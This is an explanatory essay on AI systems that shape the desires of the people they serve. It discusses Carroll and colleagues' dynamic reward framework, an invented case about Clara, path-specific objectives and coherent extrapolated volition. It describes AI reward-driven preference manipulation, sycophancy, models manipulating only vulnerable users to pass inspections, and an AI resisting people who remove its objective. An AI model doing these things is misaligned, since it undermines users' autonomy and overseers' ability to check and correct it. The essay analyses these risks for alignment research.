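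Even a warning might come too late, because by the third generation people may no longer want to change course. Ammann's test is whether they can, and they could have larger families at any time, but they are content not to. Soares raised this worry about changes people accept one at a time. Also, the parents are the ones who consent, but it is their children's desires that change, although those particular children might never have existed without their parents' choice.

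Consent at each step is therefore not enough to justify the end state. People would also have to know where the steps were leading, and be able to decide on the overall direction while enough people still had the old desires to argue for keeping them. If they understood this and went ahead, the draft's writer could be right that the result was acceptable. A population that wants fewer children is not in itself a sign that anyone has been wronged, and today's low birth rates came about without an AI planning them.

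## Can an AI be designed not to steer what people want?

People's desires change, and an AI that serves them will cause some of those changes. Its designer therefore has to decide whether it should serve the desires people had before a change, the ones they have afterwards, or some mixture. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this choice and compares eight ways of making it. It finds that each one either lets an AI influence people in ways they may not want or stops it from doing much.

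### A model in which people change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. The AI then receives a reward R(s, a, s′), where the reward function R never changes. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

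Carroll and colleagues add a person whose judgments can change. The person's state of mind, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ, and each action can change θ as well as the world. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates a step at −100 if the AI shows him a conspiracy theory and at 10 if it doesn't. Once he believes in them, he rates a step at 100 if the AI shows him one and at −100 if it doesn't. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the AI needs a further rule for scoring what happens to him.

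Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen such a rule, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward. They assume that the AI already knows how every version of a person would rate everything, but even then somebody has to choose the rule.

### Three plans for Clara

Suppose Clara wants a child, and an AI will look after her for ten years. At the start, it picks one of three plans and keeps to it: (1) leave her alone, without a child, (2) give her the child, or (3) weaken her wish for one and build her a simulated garden. The garden takes less compute than a child, so the AI can make it magnificent. The ratings below are invented.

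| What Clara gets each year | Rating by Clara as she is now | Rating by Clara after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The child | 6 | −4 |
| A weakened wish and the garden | −10 | 10 |

Weakening the wish takes a year, so Clara's current self rates the first year of that plan and her changed self rates the other nine. This assumes for now that having the child would not change her ratings.

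If the AI adds up the ratings Clara gives each year as she lives through it, the child scores 10 × 6 = 60 and the garden scores −10 + 9 × 10 = 80, so the AI weakens her wish. The other seven rules use the same numbers but count ratings from different versions of her.

| Whose ratings count | Name of the rule | Plan the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Clara as she is in each year | Real-time reward | Garden |
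| Clara as she is at the end | Final reward | Garden |
| Clara as she is at the start | Initial reward | Child |
| Clara as she would have been in each year without the AI | Natural shifts reward | Child, if her wish would have lasted |
| Clara as she is in each year, but the AI may not alter her | Constrained real-time reward | Child, if having one would not alter her |
| Clara as she is now, for this year only | Myopic reward | Child |
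| Whichever Clara the designer prefers | Privileged reward | Child or garden |
| Every Clara the AI could bring about | ParetoUD | Nothing |

Real-time and final reward both use ratings that the AI can change, and final reward gives it more freedom to change them. Under final reward, the changed Clara judges all ten years, including the one in which her earlier self objected, and the garden scores 100. Even if the AI planned only one year ahead, the garden would still score higher, by 10 to 6.

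These two rules are also the closest to how companies train AI today. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time counts each click when the user makes it, which resembles real-time reward. Developers of language models often ask people to compare answers they have already read. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because a model can earn reward by persuading them that its answer was good.

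Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which people's desires develop just as they would have if the AI had done nothing. This rules out the garden, but parenthood often changes people's values, and if it changed Clara's at all, the rule would forbid the child too. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the rule allowed only inaction.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is meant to let an AI have a good influence on people, as a teacher or therapist does. A plan passes if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. The AI then picks a passing plan that no other passing plan beats. Clara as she is now blocks the garden, as we would hope. But the changed Clara rates the child at −4, so she blocks the child. She has this veto because the AI could create her, even though she doesn't exist and never will unless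 it does.

That makes the rule a poor fit for a superintelligence. The more ways an AI can change people, the more hypothetical versions of them it has to satisfy. If, for every plan, the AI could produce a version of Clara who hated it, the rule would never let it do anything for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that if it permits nothing useful, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

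### Could better numbers settle it?

Someone might object that if Clara really hates the idea of losing her wish, she should rate the first year of the garden plan much lower than −10. Under real-time reward, she would have to rate it below −30 to protect her wish for ten years, and below −390 to protect it for a hundred. But if she may make her ratings more extreme to get her way, so may the changed Clara, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding their ratings together also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which philosophers dispute.

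Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Diana's ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the ratings and how they change must treat the two cases the same way. Yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

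The same is true of Clara. If her table had a gambling habit in place of the child, weakening the wish would seem kind. An AI would need to know more about a desire than how strong it is and how easily it would go away.

Carroll and colleagues note that a person in the model can rate what the AI does, but can't directly say which ways of moving from one state of mind to another are acceptable. They suggest adding a way to do this, which would bring the model closer to Russell's idea of preferences about how preferences change, but an AI might then try to change those preferences too.

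### How far ahead the AI plans

Since weakening Clara's wish costs something at first and pays off later, a designer might try to prevent it by making the AI short-sighted. Over H years, real-time reward gives

child: 6H

garden: −10 + 10(H − 1) = 10H − 20

The garden is ahead only when H is more than 5. An AI that planned four years ahead would give her the child.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after switching. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, an AI that uses real-time reward will cause the switch whenever it plans far enough ahead. A smaller difference only means that it has to plan further ahead. Suppose the changed Clara would enjoy her garden at 6.1 a year, barely more than the 6 she would get from the child. The AI would then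 have to look more than 161 years ahead before changing her increased the total reward, but this wouldn't protect people who never die.

Planning only a short way ahead has its own dangers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

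A short-sighted AI could also harm Clara if changing her were pleasant from the start. Suppose it could weaken her wish for a child by sending her on a year-long voyage, and she would rate that year at 8. An AI that planned only one year ahead would prefer the voyage to the child, which she would rate at 6, even if she spent the next nine years regretting the voyage. An AI that could not plan beyond a year would also be bad at much of what people want from a superintelligence, such as raising children.

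### Freezing what people want now

Initial reward, the one-person version of Dai's frozen list, gives the right answer for Clara. It scores the garden at −100 because it counts only her present preferences, so the AI gains nothing by making her like gardens.

Freezing Clara's ratings removes the AI's reason to change her into someone easier to please, but not every reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each step −10. Similarly, if Clara turned out to hate being a mother, an AI that had frozen her ratings would still record ten successful years.

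It also matters when the freezing happens. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep feeding them to him and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Asking him again every year may not help, since he will say he wants more.

For a whole population, an obvious date to choose is just before superintelligence arrives, because people's values at that time would be well documented. But those people would have had no experience of much that came later. Someone asked in the 2020s how many copies an upload should be allowed to make of itself would be guessing, and an AI that treated the guess as binding would be following an opinion that person might have dropped after a week as an upload. Averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived would avoid favouring one generation, but only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now, and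 most of the rest never heard of a computer.

A moving average is less rigid. Suppose the AI rates each year by averaging how Clara would have rated it at each point in the past fifty years. If the AI weakens her wish, her changed desires affect the average only slowly. The garden overtakes the child after about 128 years, compared with just over five under real-time reward. This would protect someone with an ordinary lifespan, but an upload might expect to live for thousands of years.

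Frozen values are also the simplest way to meet Armstrong's condition for value learners. He considers the problem of AIs manipulating their own learning fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to different sets of values and meet that condition, but adds that this kind of agent may be too restrictive.

### Serving the desires people would have had anyway

The natural shifts reward is meant to avoid both freezing people's desires and rewarding the AI for changing them. The AI predicts what Clara would have wanted each year if it had done nothing, and serves those desires. It gives her a child if she would have gone on wanting one, and takes it into account if she would have lost interest.

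This can still produce a strange result. Say that Clara, left alone, would have stopped wanting a child after three years. The AI then uses her present ratings for three years and the changed ones for seven:

child: 3 × 6 + 7 × (−4) = −10

garden: 3 × (−10) + 7 × 10 = 40

The garden plan has the highest score of the three, so the AI immediately starts weakening her wish for a child. It takes away three years of that wish because she was going to change her mind later.

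Defining "doing nothing" is a harder problem. For a recommender system, it might mean listing videos by date. If Clara is an upload and the AI runs her hardware, it could mean letting the hardware stop. Defining it for a whole society is harder still. A world without superintelligence might be one that had banned it, and people who had agreed on such a ban would probably be unusually cautious. An AI that followed their values would be serving imaginary people quite unlike the real ones. Nobody could survey those imaginary people to check the AI's predictions about them.

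Carroll and colleagues recognise that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they think the idea is still useful for analysis. They also think designers should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is sensible advice for a video site, which can fall back on showing something dull, but an AI that already runs the housing, hospitals and power stations has no such neutral option.

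### Ignoring what the AI gains by changing people

The garden plan raises Clara's ratings both by giving her a garden and by making her prefer gardens to children. Under a path-specific objective, the AI gets credit only for the first effect. It scores the garden and the child by the ratings Clara would have given if it had not changed her desires. If she would have kept wanting a child, the garden gets −100 and the child gets 60.

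*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested this in two simulations. The designers mark some part of the world as "delicate", meaning the AI should not try to control it. In the first simulation, the agent passed up opportunities to change the delicate part but still responded when something else changed it. This is an advantage over freezing, because if Clara lost interest in having a child after a long talk with her sister, the AI would notice and offer her the garden.

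The other simulation modeled a site that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, whose preferences could shift in response to what they saw. The method removed the system's incentive to manipulate those preferences. The results also showed that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety when the environment is unstable, because an AI can change people without trying to.

Saving compute could easily change people's desires as a side effect. Suppose the AI can house Clara in either of two simulated towns, and one takes less compute to run because it has no schools or playgrounds. People who live there see few children and gradually stop wanting them. An AI with a path-specific objective would gain nothing from that change, but it would have no reason to prevent it either, so it would choose the town that uses less compute. A superintelligence would make many decisions like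 this one. If the option that used less compute usually made people want less, their desires would shrink almost as surely as if the AI had intended it.

This is why Carroll and colleagues define influence by its result. On their definition, an AI influences people if their desires develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing, whether or not the AI gained from the difference. An AI that had to avoid all such influence would also avoid the town that needs little computing, but the constraint that might forbid Clara's child would apply again.

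Path-specific objectives still seem worth having. An AI with no reason to change people at least won't search for clever ways to do it, and accidental effects are easier to correct when nothing is working to preserve them.

### What would people want if they knew more?

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that an extremely powerful AI that maximised the satisfaction of human desires could probably do better by rewiring people to be perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for them as they are. They reason that people's preferences are inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all, and that one person's desires often conflict with another's. A shortage of compute adds to these conflicts, since hardware that runs Clara's child can't run her neighbour's.

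They suggested looking to theories of ideal preferences, which consult what people would want under better conditions. The best-known such proposal for AI is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. The AI would work out what people would come to want (the "extrapolated" part) and act where those wishes agree (the "coherent" part).

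In a simple hypothetical case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his request without giving him what he wants. Working out what he would want if he knew where the diamond was takes one small step, but working out what he would want after years of education and reflection takes many more, and the result may make no sense to him now.

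Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how uncertain it is, muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard the result would be to explain to the person today. The greater these are, the less the AI should act on the prediction. It should also need much stronger grounds to push people towards something than to refrain. If the system became too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

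In Clara's case, serving the desires she would have if she were better informed has an advantage over serving the desires she ends up with. The AI predicts how she would think about children without making her think that way, and persuading her afterwards would not make the prediction more correct. If she would still want the child when better informed, the AI has no reason to change her wish. It also has a strong reason not to weaken that wish if her better-informed self would be horrified to learn that an AI had done so.

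Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote. A minority who badly wanted large families could therefore block a plan to make everyone want small ones. The same rule might also let people who badly wanted to limit population block large families.

But an AI that extrapolates Clara's wishes might also conclude that she would not want a child if she understood how scarce compute was. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helper should back down if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He doesn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence that grants wishes. The AI might overrule Clara in favor of what a wiser version of her would want, and she would have only the AI's report of what that was.

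Carroll and colleagues class the proposal as a privileged reward, meaning that the designer has decided in advance which version of a person is the right one. They doubt that anyone could learn what that version wants, since people can't give feedback from an ideal state of mind. Derek's case is also a problem for the proposal, because if the ideal Derek wanted the real one to write poetry, satisfying that wish could still make the real Derek miserable.

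Yudkowsky himself also pointed out that people's future wishes depend partly on what the AI does, which in turn depends on its prediction of their wishes. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite regress. He presented the proposal only as a starting point, to be used first to find out what people's extrapolated selves would choose to replace it, and he warned that he might abandon it within a year.

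Predicting culture is hard even without that regress. If a small error in the prediction doubled every ten years, it would be about a thousand times as large after a century. The AI would also have to predict discoveries that it and other AIs had not yet made, and if it could do that, it would have made them already. Yudkowsky's measure of spread addresses this by keeping the AI from acting on what it can't foresee. The measure may therefore give the AI little guidance about the distant future, which is when population growth would make compute scarce.

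### When each shapes the other

All these difficulties arise because the AI influences the same desires it follows, which creates a feedback loop. A tour guide would be in a similar position if he always took the group where it voted to go but also gave all the talks about the possible destinations. Even an honest guide will affect the votes, and after a month the group may be somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start.

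A simple calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose that in each generation the AI gives people what they want, and that in the process the number of children the average couple wants moves up or down by 0.04 at random. Random steps partly cancel, so after 100 generations the typical distance from the starting point is

0.04 × √100 = 0.4

There could be a steady downward push of 0.004 per generation as well, perhaps because smaller families are a little easier for the AI to provide for. After 100 generations, that push would also have moved the average by 0.4. Nobody would notice it in any one generation, because the random changes are ten times as large.

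A designer could counter these changes by having the AI also move the average a tenth of the way back to today's value in each generation. Random changes would then typically leave the average within about 0.09 of where it began, and the steady push would move it by only about 0.04. This would keep human desires close to what they are now for as long as the AI lasted, but it would do so by steering people, and it would let people alive today overrule their descendants. If a later generation had good reasons to want smaller families, the AI would work against it. If that generation tried to remove the correction, an AI that had it as part of its objective would have a reason to stop them.

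A looser anchor would have the AI disregard any engineered desire unless a species with that desire could have evolved and survived using Stone Age tools. This would leave culture free to change and would rule out engineering people to want only a garden. It might protect the desire for children, although a species without that desire could have survived before contraception, because the desire for sex was enough to produce children. It would also protect traits most people would be glad to lose. If psychopathy is largely genetic and parents chose to remove it, the AI would still have to give weight to what psychopaths would have wanted.

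A superintelligence would certainly see people's desires drifting, but whether it would look for a better answer than letting them drift depends on its objective. If its objective is to serve whoever is alive, and they approve of each change, it has no reason to object on behalf of their ancestors.

Another reply is that the AI should hold fixed only what people want for its own sake and let their other desires change as they learn more. Suppose we ask Clara why she wants a child. If she says she just does, the AI must leave that desire alone. If she wants someone to look after her in old age, an AI that could look after her would remove the reason, and there would be nothing wrong with the wish fading. The distinction is useful, but people often can't say which of their reasons is basic. They also sometimes want to change even their basic drives, as people who take appetite drugs do.

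A superintelligence could also do a limited job, such as curing diseases and making sure that nobody builds a more dangerous AI, and then switch itself off. That would break the loop, and it is the most reliable of these ways to avoid steering human desires. But people would then have to share out compute among themselves, and they would lose most of what they might have hoped to get from a superintelligence.

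### Governing how desires change

Kanwal and Tran respond to results like those of Carroll and colleagues by no longer trying to identify which version of a person an AI should serve. Because preferences will change whatever an AI does, they propose controlling the path of that change. This is similar to how engineers control a ship's course by monitoring its heading and correcting it, except that the people whose preferences are changing also have a say in the destination.

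They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and general values. For Clara, these might be a pang when she sees a pram, a plan to have a child next year, an idea of herself as a mother, and a belief that family matters. Easing the pang at her request would be much less serious for an AI to do than altering her idea of herself. The three-plan example can't express this difference because it uses a single number for all four layers.

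The evidence also suggests when people are easiest to influence. Making a choice can cause people to value what they chose more highly, mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Someone who has longed for a child for years may therefore be harder to influence than someone who has never thought about it. If so, an AI trying to reduce demand would be most effective if it started with young people.

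Besides the earlier conditions of reflective endorsement, sound information and limits on manipulation, they want changes to be coherent and to leave people more able to act for themselves. The garden plan would fail these conditions if the AI hid what it was doing. It is less clear whether the plan would fail if the AI were open and the changed Clara warmly endorsed the result. Her earlier self would not have endorsed it, so someone has to decide which Clara must approve, and when. The eight rules make this choice in different ways.

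The proposal improves on them by judging how desires change as well as what they become, as Ammann's test does. But an AI could still treat the conditions as targets. If it earned a higher score whenever people said they endorsed a change, it would learn to make people say so. The conditions would have to limit the AI and be checked by someone it could not influence, but a superintelligence might be able to influence anyone.

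### Rules in developers' documents

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how Claude and OpenAI's models should behave, already tell the models not to manipulate people and to respect their autonomy. An AI that followed these rules could tell Clara about the shortage of compute and argue that one child was enough, but it could not secretly fill her days with stories about exhausted parents.

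Unlike all eight ways of scoring Clara's life, a rule like this forbids certain methods outright, so the AI can't make up for using them by producing enough satisfaction later. Because the documents are public, outsiders can compare what a model does with what its developer said it would do.

The text affects a model only through training, though, and other parts of training can work against it. OpenAI did not want its models to flatter people, but it still produced a version of GPT-4o that did. Models can also learn to manipulate only the people who are vulnerable to it, as Williams and Carroll's did, so a model could break the rule and still pass most inspections. A superintelligence would be better at telling when someone was inspecting it.

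Even an AI that sincerely obeyed the rule would have to decide what counts as manipulation. For a chatbot, ruling out lies, threats and tricks is usually enough. But if a superintelligence could win any argument honestly, a ban on manipulation wouldn't tell it which honest conversation to have with Clara. It could give her the facts that she herself would think most relevant, show her the best case for each choice, or let her talk to people instead. Any of these would be better than choosing the conversation that saved the most compute, but to choose one of them for that reason, the AI would have to care about more than obeying the ban.
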